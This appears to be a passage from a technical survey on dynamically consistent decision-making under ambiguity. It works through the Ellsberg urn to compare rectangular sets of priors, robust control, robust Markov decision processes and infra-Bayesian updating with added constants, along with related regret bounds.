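Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of priors also reflects the agent's reasoning about its later choices, so it need not match the compositions the agent thinks possible. The set can include a prior with 50 red balls even if the agent does not believe that the urn might contain 50. This is a fair account of what the set means, but the agent still chooses a 1/4 chance over a 1/3 chance. Epstein and Schneider concede that the lost preference is intuitive.

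*Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) shows that, for the urn, shrinking the set instead of enlarging it avoids the strange priors only by making the agent indifferent to ambiguity. Suppose a rectangular set lies inside the original one and contains priors that give blue probabilities b and b′. Pasting the marginal of the first onto the conditional of the second gives red the probability (1/3 + b) / (1 + 3b′). Every prior in the original set gives red 1/3, so the fraction must equal 1/3 and b must equal b′. The only rectangular sets inside the original are therefore single priors, and an agent with a single prior is indifferent to ambiguity.

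Riedel and colleagues therefore let the agent choose priors outside the information it has, within limits. They require an agent told a single distribution to use it. They also require the agent to prefer one act to another if the first act is better under every distribution in the information and the next message will settle the outcomes of both. With dynamic consistency, these conditions keep the chosen set inside the rectangular hull. The agent may choose a rectangular set smaller than the hull, but by the calculation above it still cannot have both of Ellsberg's preferences.

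Rectangular sets are less strange when the agent is ignorant about each step separately. In Epstein and Schneider's example, a process moves up or down by 1 at each date, and the agent knows only that the chance of moving up lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2. If that is all it knows at every date, whatever has happened before, then the chance could be near the top of the range today and near the bottom tomorrow, so pasting adds nothing that the agent had ruled out. In the urn, by contrast, someone fixed the number of blue balls once, and it affects both the message and the chances after it.

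### Enlarging the beliefs of a panel of experts

*Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2022) presents the enlargement as a procedure for a decision maker with a panel of experts, each with one prior. If every expert finds one policy at least as good as another, the decision maker agrees. If the experts disagree, the decision maker ranks the policies by maxmin. The first rule is dynamically consistent but leaves some policies unranked, and the second rule causes the reversals.

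Bastianello and colleagues' procedure adds experts to the panel, which can break unanimous agreements but cannot create them. The new panel must meet two conditions. After any message, it must keep every unanimous ranking that the old panel would have had. Before the message, it must keep every unanimous ranking of policies whose payoffs depend only on the message. Each new expert must therefore agree with some old expert about how likely each message is, and with some old expert about everything else once the message arrives. They prove that the largest panel meeting both conditions is the rectangular hull.

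Smaller enlargements do not suffice. Suppose the agent adds only the prior with 18 red balls and its averages with the original priors. The bet on blue or green is still worth 2/3 and the bet on red or green 1/2, so the original reversal remains. Bastianello and colleagues say the same about adding only the prior with 50 red balls, but that addition lowers the value of the bet on blue or green to 4/9, which removes this reversal. Other reversals remain. For example, before the message the agent values the bet on red at 1/3 and a bet that pays 1/2 if the ball is not green at 1/4, but after the message it values them at 2/5 and 1/2, so its preference reverses.

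The procedure can also overturn a ranking on which all the original experts agreed. In another of their examples, a new virus may be deadly (red), a false alarm (blue) or a known seasonal flu (green). Every expert gives the deadly virus a probability of 1/3, and the false alarm may have any probability from 1/90 to 59/90. A lockdown makes the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open makes it popular only if the virus is not. Every expert therefore gives staying open a 2/3 chance of popularity and a lockdown 1/3. The government will soon learn whether the virus is the flu. After the enlargement, the lowest probability of popularity is about 0.12 for the lockdown and about 0.04 for staying open, so the lockdown is the maxmin choice. The 0.04 comes from a pasted prior that gives the deadly virus a probability of 89/93.

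Bastianello and colleagues defend the result as the caution of a government that foresees regret. But if the government can wait for the news, it can plan to lock down only if the virus is not the flu. This third plan is worth about 0.34, more than either of the other two. The full lockdown is best only if the government must commit in advance, and then the government overrides its experts for the sake of dynamic consistency, which it doesn't need because it has no later choice to make.

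### A set of priors for each schedule

Whether a set of priors is rectangular depends on the information schedule. If the agent learns the colour in one step, every set is rectangular, because the conditionals are then certainties and recombining them with the marginals adds no new priors.

Suppose the message reveals whether the ball is red. Every prior in the original set gives red a probability of 1/3, and the probability of blue given "not red" ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Combining the marginal of 1/3 with any of these conditionals gives blue a probability between 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6 and 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2. The resulting set of priors is the original set, so the original set is rectangular under this schedule.

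The enlarged set isn't rectangular when the agent first learns whether the outcome is red. One prior in the set gives red a probability of 5/9, and another gives blue a probability of 1/4 once red is ruled out. Combining the first prior's probability of red with the second's conditional probabilities gives red 5/9, blue 1/9 and green 1/3. This combined prior is outside the set, because it gives red a probability of 5/6 given "not green", and the set's maximum is 2/3.

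An agent that enlarged its set to prepare for a message about green can therefore become inconsistent if the message is about red. For example, it may have to choose between a bet on blue and a sure 3/10 if the ball is not red, where both pay nothing on red. With the enlarged set, the agent values the bet at 1/6 beforehand. It values the sure payment at 3/10 · 4/9 = 2/15, because "not red" may have a probability as low as 4/9, so it plans to bet on blue. Once it learns that the ball is not red, the bet is worth 1/4 and the payment 3/10, so it abandons the plan. With the original set, the payment would have been worth 3/10 · 2/3 = 1/5 beforehand, so the agent would have chosen it from the start and would not have changed its choice.

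The agent must therefore know its schedule before it can choose the right set. The theorem does not cover changes in beliefs that the schedule leaves out, such as those caused by unforeseen retraining.

### The contingencies that the agent envisages

Hill objects that only the messages the agent itself expects should count. The objection rests on a construction that gives each of these messages its own set of distributions and pastes a set of beliefs about the messages onto them. The messages need not be mutually exclusive, as the cells of a partition are, and one of them may be silence.

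For the urn, suppose that the agent expects to hear nothing with probability π, and that silence tells it nothing about the ball. Otherwise it will hear whether the ball is green. After silence it keeps the original set, so blue-or-green is worth 2/3. If it were certain to hear a message, the bet would be worth 4/9, as with the rectangular hull. Its present value is

π · 2/3 + (1 − π) · 4/9,

while red-or-green is worth 1/2 either way. The agent prefers blue-or-green if π exceeds 1/4. It also prefers red to blue for any π, so it has both of Ellsberg's preferences and is consistent by Hill's definition. His own numerical example, for a similar urn, sets the probability of silence at 2/3. At that value, blue-or-green is worth 16/27, or about 0.59.

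The calculation also shows that the argument requires a substantial chance of silence. An agent that thinks a message more than 75 percent likely loses the preference for blue-or-green. Even at π = 2/3, the agent values the bet on red at 13/45, or about 0.29, which is less than the known chance of 1/3. Rectangularity therefore still lowers the bet's value, though by less here. Hill proves that his condition is equivalent to the standard one once each state also specifies which message the agent receives. His agent has a rectangular set over pairs of colours and messages, so he has applied Epstein and Schneider's condition to a richer schedule.

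A harder case for Hill is an agent that chooses its schedule. Suppose it can either bet now or first hear whether the ball is green. Hill holds that a dynamically consistent agent's set of priors will depend on which it chooses. It may keep its original set if it bets now, but its set must be rectangular if it chooses to hear first. He compares this to insurance, where the probability of damage can depend on the policy a person buys. The comparison is weak, because insurance can change how carefully people behave, whereas asking about the ball changes neither the ball nor the urn, yet could reduce the agent's lowest probability for red from 1/3 to 1/5.

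Hill also proves that such an agent never has a reason to refuse information if and only if its set of priors after accepting lies inside its set after declining. He notes that a suitable set always exists, since a single prior will do. For the urn, the calculation by Riedel and colleagues shows that an agent that starts with the original set and wants never to refuse the message about green must adopt a single prior as soon as it agrees to listen.

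Hill's argument is more useful in applied work, where an analyst and a decision maker can agree beforehand on what the decision maker will learn. That agreement and dynamic consistency together imply a rectangular set of priors, so the analyst does not need to justify rectangularity separately.

### Robust control and weaker consistency

Some widely used sets of priors are not rectangular. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a method for making decisions that still work when one's model is somewhat wrong. Their agent has a reference model p and considers every model q that is close enough to it. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which for a single date is

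d(q, p) = Σ q(s) · log( q(s) / p(s) ), summed over all states s.

The quantity d(q, p) is zero when the models q and p agree and grows as they diverge. The set of priors is a ball containing every q with d(q, p) at most some radius.

The ball is not rectangular because its radius limits the relative entropy of the whole model, which is the relative entropy of its marginal plus the average relative entropy of its conditionals. A model that departs far from the reference about the next message can depart only a little afterwards, but pasting can combine two large departures. For example, if the reference gives the three colours equal probabilities and the radius is 0.06, the ball contains both (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (4/9, 2/9, 1/3), listed as red, blue and green. The first has relative entropy 0.059, all of it from the marginal, and the second has 0.038, all of it from the conditional. Pasting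 the first marginal onto the second conditional gives (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), which is outside the ball because its relative entropy is 0.087.

Hansen and Sargent keep the ball of models but change the update rule. As Epstein and Schneider reconstruct it, the agent first finds its best plan and the model in the ball that is worst for that plan. When a message arrives, the agent calculates how far this worst model still is from the reference, given the message. It then keeps only the updated models within that distance, so the new worst case can't be further from the reference than the original plan allowed.

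The result is a weaker form of dynamic consistency that applies only to comparisons with the chosen plan. If another plan will be at least as good as the chosen one after every message, it must be at least as good now. The agent therefore carries out its best plan, although its ranking of two other plans may change.

The agent's choices can also depend on events that did not happen. Epstein and Schneider describe two savers who reach the same point with the same wealth and face the same prices from then on. They differ only in the prices they would have faced at this date if another event had occurred. That difference changes the original plan, and therefore the worst model and the new radius, so the two savers consume different amounts. Carrying out the plan also does not show that the agent needs a set of priors, since an agent with the worst model as its single prior would choose the same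 plan. The case for robust control therefore has to rest on how the agent behaves in other problems.

Epstein and Schneider instead propose replacing the ball with its rectangular hull, or defining a separate ball for the beliefs about each next step. In the urn example, taking the hull rules out an intuitive choice. They know of no such choice that the hull of an entropy ball would rule out, but they admit that they cannot prove there is none.

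### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers met the same condition while trying to compute good policies. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each one. (These states are positions that the agent passes through, unlike the states of the urn, which are full descriptions of the facts.) The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each move brings a reward. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and wants the policy with the best worst-case total reward. One can picture an adversary, usually called nature, that picks the probabilities.

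In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems if nature picks the probabilities for every pair of state and action separately. The set is then called sa-rectangular. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem later studied the looser s-rectangular sets, in which nature's choices in different states are independent but its choices for different actions in one state may be linked. For an sa-rectangular set, the best worst-case value v(s) of a state satisfies

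v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ], summed over all next states s′.

Here r is the reward and γ < 1 is the discount factor. This is a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation of dynamic programming, and it has the same form as the backward calculation for the urn. An algorithm can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true values.

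This method fails without rectangularity. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem has no such shrinking operator and is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the difficulty to the static formulation, in which nature picks all the probabilities once, before the process begins. If the set is not rectangular, the probabilities in one state constrain those in another, and the dynamic programming equations no longer hold. In the dynamic formulation, nature may pick again in every state after seeing the history. The equations then hold for any compact set, and if the set is also convex and has a suitable membership test, the optimal policy can be computed efficiently.

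In the urn example, static nature fills the urn once, and a bet on blue or green is worth 2/3 whatever the mix. Dynamic nature can first act as if there were 45 blue balls, which makes green as unlikely as possible. After "not green", it can act as if there were only 15, which leaves blue a chance of 1/3. The bet is then worth 4/9, as with the rectangular hull. Letting nature choose again has the same effect as pasting and makes the problem easier to solve, but if the unknown quantity is fixed, the solution allows for a change that cannot happen.

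*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explicitly links rectangular transition sets to Epstein and Schneider's preferences and to dynamic consistency. It also describes models that relax rectangularity by letting a few uncertain factors drive the transitions in many states. The factors may vary independently even though the transitions do not, which can keep the problem tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls such sets r-rectangular and shows that they are not tractable in general. It gives an example with two states, two actions and one factor in which, for some rewards and starting probabilities, every optimal policy is non-stationary whatever the discount factor, so the best action depends on more than the current state. It also proves that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, necessary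 for Bellman equations and for a single policy that is optimal from every starting point. Special cases outside this result keep these properties only with extra assumptions.

A rectangular set can also limit what an agent learns. If the probability at each step can take any value in the same range regardless of earlier steps, as in the process that moves up or down by 1, the agent learns nothing about the next step from past observations. Epstein and Schneider avoid this by letting the range for the next step depend on the history, which their theorem permits.

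In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) take another approach, for agents that must learn while acting. Their agent starts with a class of models, each of which assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over what the agent will observe. Nature must stay within the sets of a true model but may choose differently in every round and react to the past. Each model is therefore rectangular across rounds, but the class as a whole is not, because the same model must hold in every round. This lets the agent learn which models hold. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's total reward with the best it could guarantee if it knew a true model. For robust Markov decision processes that run in repeated episodes, they prove a bound on the shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, improving on an earlier bound that grew with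 its 2/3 power. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same bound.

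## Updating rules that keep the original plan

An agent that enlarges its set of priors until the set is rectangular avoids reversals by changing its plan in advance. It can instead keep the original set and plan, and change how it chooses after a message arrives. Its choice after "not green" then depends on what green would have paid, so it gives up consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent select which priors to update. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, the agent updates every prior but also records the expected utility under each prior from the branch that did not occur.

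### Selecting the priors that support the plan

Suppose green pays 1, so the agent plans to back blue. Under a prior that gives blue probability b, backing blue is at least as good as backing red exactly when b is at least 1/3. After learning "not green", the agent discards the priors with b below 1/3 and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. The probability of blue then ranges from 1/2 to 3/5, and that of red from 2/5 to 1/2. Backing blue is worth 1/2 and backing red 2/5, so the agent carries out its plan. If green pays nothing, the agent plans to back red and keeps only the priors with b at most 1/3. After updating, backing red is worth 1/2 and backing blue 1/3, so the agent again carries out its plan.

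Let g be the agent's plan and E the event it learns. A prior supports g if, under that prior, g has at least as much expected utility as every available plan that has the same payoffs as g outside E. Hanany and Klibanoff consider all rules that apply Bayes' rule to some of the priors. They prove that such a rule preserves g exactly when at least one of the updated priors that minimize g's expected utility comes from a supporting prior.

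This is enough for the agent to keep g. Let r be a supporting prior whose update is a worst case for g, and let f be an alternative with the same payoffs as g outside E. After learning E, the agent values f at its lowest conditional expected utility, which is at most E_r[u(f) | E]. Because r supports g, E_r[u(f) | E] is at most E_r[u(g) | E], which is the agent's value for g. So the agent does not prefer f to g after the update.

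To build an updated set, the agent updates a supporting prior r, then may add the update of any prior that gives g at least as much conditional expected utility as r does, as long as the set stays closed and convex. In the urn with green paying 1, an agent that starts from b = 2/5 updates its probability of blue to 6/11 and may add the update of any prior with a higher b. If it starts from b = 1/3, it can keep every prior with b from 1/3 to 1/2, which gives the largest set that preserves the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff focus mainly on the largest set because it shows how far the agent must depart from prior-by-prior updating.

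They also assume that the agent may randomise among its options, which guarantees that the plan is optimal under at least one prior in the set. Without randomisation, there may be no such prior. Suppose the agent has to choose among a bet on blue, a bet on green and a sure 1/4. Each bet is worth 1/6, so the agent takes the sure 1/4. But every prior in the set gives either blue or green a probability of at least 1/3, so that choice is not optimal under any of them. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the two bets, the mixture is worth 1/3 and the sure 1/4 is no longer the best option.

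### Why the other options matter

The agent's updated beliefs depend on its menu, the set of options it had, including those it rejected. Suppose the menu also includes the sure 11/20 from the earlier example, which the agent can take if the ball is not green, and green still pays 1. The agent still plans to back blue, but a prior now supports this plan only if it gives blue a probability of at least 11/20 after "not green". This requires b to be at least 11/27, or about 0.41, where 1/3 was enough before. Adding an option that the agent rejects has narrowed its range for blue, although the agent has learned nothing more about the urn. The updated set is therefore hard to read as an opinion about how many blue balls there are.

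Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the update cannot, in general, depend on the plan alone. It could in the example above, since the priors with b of at least 11/27 preserve the plan with or without the third option. The urn can also show why this fails in general. Let every option pay 1/2 on green, and let the agent's plan pay 1/4 on red and 1/2 on blue, so that it is worth 5/12 under every prior. Consider two possible alternatives to this plan.

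- One alternative pays 3/5 on red and 1/4 on blue. It is worth about 0.41 beforehand, slightly less than the plan, and only priors with b of at least 7/15 support the plan against it.
- The other pays nothing on red and 9/10 on blue. It is worth 2/5 beforehand, and only priors with b of at most 5/24 support the plan against it.

The plan pays more on blue than on red, so its worst case after "not green" is the lowest b that the agent has kept. That b must be at least 7/15 if the agent turned down the bet that favours red, and at most 5/24 if it turned down the bet that favours blue, so no single updated set works for both menus.

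The update never needs to depend on options that are worse than some other available option in every state in E. It also does not have to depend on which of several equally good plans the agent picked, although removing that dependence can eliminate the agent's ambiguity. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, with three states and four options that tie for best, the first state has an updated probability between 0.125 and 0.6 if the agent picked one option, and between 0.6 and 7/9 if it picked another. An agent that must use the same set of probabilities in both cases is left with the single value 0.6.

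The rules also fall short of full dynamic consistency, since they protect only the plan the agent chose. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule giving a maxmin agent a new set of distributions can always preserve the ranking of the options the agent rejected, keep the plan ahead of acts that were never available, or prevent a strict preference from weakening into a tie. The urn can illustrate the tie. Suppose green pays 1 and the agent may divide 3 units of utility between red and blue. Its best plan is to put 2 on red and 1 on blue, which is worth 4/3 under every prior, while an even split is worth 5/4. After learning "not green", the agent would shift utility towards red if its lowest probability for red were above 1/2, and towards blue if it were below. It therefore keeps the plan only if that probability is exactly 1/2, in which case the plan and the even split are both worth 3/2.

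Hanany and Klibanoff reply that an agent acts on a reversal only if the reversal affects the plan it chose, and that the usual arguments about sure losses concern only such cases. This is a good defence of the condition as a guard against loss, but it gives up the other benefit of dynamic consistency, being able to infer from the agent's later preferences what it would have wanted beforehand.

If the set of priors is already rectangular for the message, the agent can keep its original plan without these rules. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that in this case an agent using the largest permitted set keeps every prior, so their rule agrees with prior-by-prior updating. In the urn example, the set is rectangular if the message reveals only whether the ball is red.

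Other theorists keep consequentialism under every schedule and instead drop the assumption that the agent cares only about which outcome it gets in which state. Their agents may also care about when uncertainty resolves. Hanany and Klibanoff object that this does not preserve Ellsberg's preferences in the urn with a message, because a consequentialist still makes the same choice in both menus, whatever its preferences about timing.

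### Maximum likelihood updating

Maximum likelihood updating also discards priors, but it keeps those that gave the message the highest probability, regardless of the plan. In the urn it keeps only b = 1/2, so the agent bets on blue in both menus and breaks its plan when green pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule would also allow the agent to keep that prior alone when green pays 1, but when green pays nothing, that prior counts most strongly against the plan.

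Intermediate rules keep every prior under which the message had a probability of at least α times its highest probability under any prior, for some fraction α. Maximum likelihood updating is the case α = 1. In the urn, the highest probability of "not green" is 5/6 and the lowest is 1/2, so any α up to 3/5 keeps the whole set and amounts to prior-by-prior updating. For larger α, the agent keeps the priors with b of at least 5α/6 − 1/3. Red is worth 2/5 for every α, because b = 1/2 always survives, while the value of blue rises with α and reaches 2/5 at α = 2/3. Below 2/3 the agent bets on red in both menus, and above it on blue in both, so changing α only changes which of the two plans it breaks. At exactly 2/3 it is indifferent between red and blue, but it would give up either plan for the sure 11/20.

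Hanany and Klibanoff's result about menus implies that every rule in a large class, which Gilboa and Schmeidler described in 1993, sometimes fails to keep the original plan. These rules apply Bayes' rule to some or all of the priors, chosen without regard to the menu or the plan. The class includes prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating. It also includes Dempster–Shafer updating for sets of priors like the urn's, where that rule gives the same result as maximum likelihood.

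### Measures with an added constant

The infra-Bayesian update keeps every prior and changes what the agent stores about each one. The version described here is the finite one that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

A measure with an added constant is a pair (m, c). The measure m gives every state a weight of at least 0, and the weights need not sum to 1. The constant c is a number of at least 0. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the pair gives an act f the value

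Σ m(s) · u(f(s)) + c, summed over all states s.

The agent has a set of such pairs and values each act at the lowest value any pair gives it. Before the agent receives any message, each m is a prior and each c is 0, so the agent is an ordinary maxmin agent.

Now suppose that the agent learns E, and that g is its plan. It replaces every pair (m, c) with a new pair (m′, c′), where

m′(s) = m(s) if s is in E, and 0 otherwise

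c′ = c + Σ m(s) · u(g(s)), summed over the states s outside E.

Updating removes the weights outside E from the measure but adds the utility the agent expected from those states to the constant. In the urn, after the agent learns "not green", the prior that gives blue probability b becomes a measure with weight 1/3 on red and b on blue. The constant is 2/3 − b if green would have paid 1, and 0 if green would have paid nothing.

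| Prior | Constant if green pays 1 | Red, green pays 1 | Blue, green pays 1 | Red, green pays 0 | Blue, green pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| b = 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b = 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lowest over the whole set | | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When green would have paid 1, the agent bets on blue, which is worth 2/3, compared with 1/2 for red. When green would have paid nothing, it bets on red, which is worth 1/3, compared with 1/6 for blue. The evidence about the ball is the same in both cases, and only the payoff on green differs.

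The bottom row repeats the values the four bets had before the message. The update is consistent because the new value of f is the old value of the plan "f within E, g outside it", so the agent ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start.

With unnormalised weights but no constants, the agent would value red at 1/3 and blue at 1/6 in both menus, and would break its plan when green pays 1. Leaving the weights unnormalised preserves the information that the message was likelier under b = 1/2 than under b = 1/6. But small weights give low values, so a worst-case reasoner using the weights alone tends to rely on the priors that gave the message a low probability. The constant corrects for this by adding each prior's expected utility from the states the message rules out.

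A final step rescales the values so that an act with utility 0 throughout E is worth 0 and an act with utility 1 throughout E is worth 1. Rescaling never changes the ranking. If green pays 1, the two acts are worth 1/6 and 1 before rescaling, a gap of 5/6. Blue becomes (2/3 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 3/5, and red becomes 2/5. If green pays nothing, the gap is 1/2, so red becomes 2/3 and blue becomes 1/3. For an agent with one prior, the gap is the probability of E and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. With many priors, the gap measures how much the agent's guaranteed utility depends on what happens within E, so it can vary with the payoff on green even though the message is the same.

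This update preserves more than Hanany and Klibanoff's rules do. In the example where the agent divides 3 units between red and blue, the agent still strictly prefers its plan, which it values at 4/3, to the alternative, which it values at 5/4. The update also depends only on the plan's payoff outside E, not on the menu, so the two alternatives that required different updated sets now require the same one. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility results do not apply, because they cover agents that still maximise their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions after the message, and the infra-Bayesian agent no longer does.

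The drawback is that the agent's preferences become stranger. Suppose green pays 1 and the agent, having heard "not green", prefers blue. Now add a bonus of 1 to both bets, paid on red and on blue, so that the agent is certain to receive it. (One can rescale the utilities afterwards.) Red is then worth 4/3 and blue 7/6, so the agent switches to red. Certainty independence forbids this switch. The agent satisfied that axiom at the start but violates it after one message, because the bonus removes the advantage that green had over the other colours.

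The agent must also know what it would have received in the branch that did not occur. In the urn problem, the bet specifies this. In a longer problem, it depends on what the agent would have done in that branch, so the agent must work out that part of its plan before it can update. The updated set also depends on the utility function, so two agents with the same priors and evidence may end up with different sets because they want different things. Infra-Bayesian agents with different aims therefore generally cannot share beliefs after updating, as Bayesian agents can.

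Kosoy and Appel also let the agent assign ordinary probabilities to several sets of this kind, each a hypothesis. The agent averages the hypotheses' worst-case values, weighted by these probabilities. When a message arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by that hypothesis's gap and rescales the results to sum to 1, much as a Bayesian multiplies by likelihoods. If a hypothesis implies that the agent's remaining choices make no difference, its gap is 0, so its probability becomes 0. This partly answers the worry that the possibility of an unavoidable disaster would leave a worst-case reasoner unable to choose. The disaster lowers the value of every option equally, so it does not affect the choice.

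### Should a closed branch matter?

Two agents with the same set of priors have both been told "not green", and each may now bet on red or on blue for the same prize. One bets on blue and the other on red, and the only difference between them is a prize for green that neither can win any more. To a consequentialist, this looks like a mistake. By the priors it started with, the agent that bets on blue has a guaranteed chance of 1/3, and betting on red would have given it 2/5.

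A coin example sharpens the complaint. An agent will see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two reward schemes is in force and has no probabilities for them. Under the copying scheme, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the reversing scheme, it earns 1/2 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 1/10 for saying "heads". Before the toss, always saying "tails" has a worst-case expected reward of 1/2, compared with 3/10 for naming the side that came up, so the agent plans to always say "tails".

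The coin lands heads. Saying "heads" now guarantees 1/10 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, but the infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails". Its constant for the copying scheme is 1/2, the utility it expected under that scheme from the coin landing tails. Its constant for the reversing scheme is only 1/4, so it guards less against copying than against reversing, even though it can no longer receive the utility included in these constants.

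Defenders can reply that the complaint assumes the agent values each event separately, which it never did. Machina gave up consequentialism because an agent without expected utility preferences does not value events this way, and ignoring the closed branch imposes that separation on it later. In the urn, the agent accepted the risk of hearing "not green" as part of its bet on blue-or-green. On this view, an agent that switches to red treats half of that bet as if it had been offered alone. Hanany and Klibanoff also suggest a psychological reading in which such rules describe people whose later preferences support the choices they have already made.

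Machina's argument explains why the agent's earlier preferences involve the closed branch, but it does not establish that the later preferences must too. An agent could value the bet as a whole before the branch closes and then value only what remains.

Kosoy gives a different reply. Because priors are subjective, one could equally ask why a Bayesian's present beliefs should be related to its past ones by Bayes' rule, and some philosophers think they need not be. She finds it more useful to ask what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions, for instance by settling how its later selves or successors will act. It wants them to do what it considers best, so it will have them use Bayes' rule if it has one prior, or the update with constants if it has a set of priors and reasons from the worst case.

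She adds a reason from learning theory. Researchers judge a learning algorithm by how well it does under its initial prior, so an algorithm built to do well by that standard should keep using it throughout the run.

Kosoy also says that the earlier self should not bind the later one if the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self will have finished long calculations that the earlier one could not do. The agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways the standard rule does not allow, but the earlier self could not have predicted the direction of the change. The standard rule applies again if one counts the results of the calculations as evidence.

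This reply is convincing about what an agent with control over its future would want, but the parallel with Bayes' rule holds only in part. A Bayesian's later self doesn't need to be bound, because it reaches the choice its earlier self wanted by considering only the states that remain possible. A maxmin agent's later self reaches that choice only if it adopts the earlier self's concern with green. So Kosoy's argument gives the earlier self a reason to impose the update, but it gives the later self a reason to obey only if the later self already cares about having been consistent.

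People who sympathise with the update often cite counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for a small sum. On tails, it pays the agent a large sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that ignores the closed branch refuses to pay on heads, and so does badly on average. But the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, whereas in the urn, green pays the same whatever the agent does after "not green". Someone can therefore think it right to pay the predictor and still see no reason to bet on blue.

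### What the learning results establish

Infra-Bayesianism began as an attempt to describe agents that learn about a world too complicated for them to model exactly. Standard learning guarantees usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can be right about some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose the learner bets on a new draw from the urn in every round. The share of red balls is a fixed θ that the learner does not know, and before each draw an adversary chooses how to divide the remaining balls between blue and green. An agent that knew θ could guarantee an average payoff of θ per round by betting on red, or 1 − θ by betting on blue-or-green. The learner's regret after T rounds is T times the larger of these, minus the learner's expected total winnings. If regret grows more slowly than T, the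 average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Appel and Kosoy use this measure of regret. Their algorithm estimates which hypotheses hold by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of the total wealth, who gains whenever the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast strays from it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can gain more than that total, so the forecasts cannot stray from a true hypothesis for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, their total squared error relative to any true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1/100, this is about 12, however many rounds there are.

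When hypotheses are sets, a forecast can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that a particular action earns at least 0.7 on average. If the action actually earns 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast fits the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that gains when the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the total overestimate to roughly the square root of T.

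Their bound for robust Markov decision processes improves on the earlier one only over long runs. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, it grows as H · √(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as H² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), but one factor of H came from a looser assumption about rewards. If that factor is removed from the earlier bound, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. For robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis is a linear constraint on what the learner may observe, the bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space, while an earlier bound by Kosoy grew with the square of that dimension.

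Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, show that an efficient algorithm can learn a special case of the linear problem. In each round the learner picks an arm, which is a point in a ball, and observes an outcome, which is a point in another ball. The reward is a known linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome, and an adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes that satisfies them. The solutions to these equations must also not come close to only touching the edge of the outcome ball, because a small error in the equations could then make a large difference.

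In a simple version of the method, the learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It represents what it has learned about the equations by an ellipsoid, which it enlarges whenever an average falls outside. It then plays the arm with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes that the ellipsoid allows. Regret is of order n + T/√n, which is lowest at about T^(2/3) when n is about T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak's full method reduces this to about √T in polynomial time. No learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

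Both papers use sets of distributions without added constants. Each round is a separate choice, and the learner's benchmark is what it could guarantee in every round, so it has no closed branch to keep track of. The theorems support learning with sets of distributions, but they don't help settle the dispute over how to update.

Aryal and colleagues implement the update for problems in which the agent's actions do not change its state. Because the update is linear, their program only needs to track the corners of the set, which in the urn are b = 1/6 and b = 1/2. As a check, they gave the agent a single measure and ran it on four two-armed bandits (choices between two actions with unknown chances of reward), and its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

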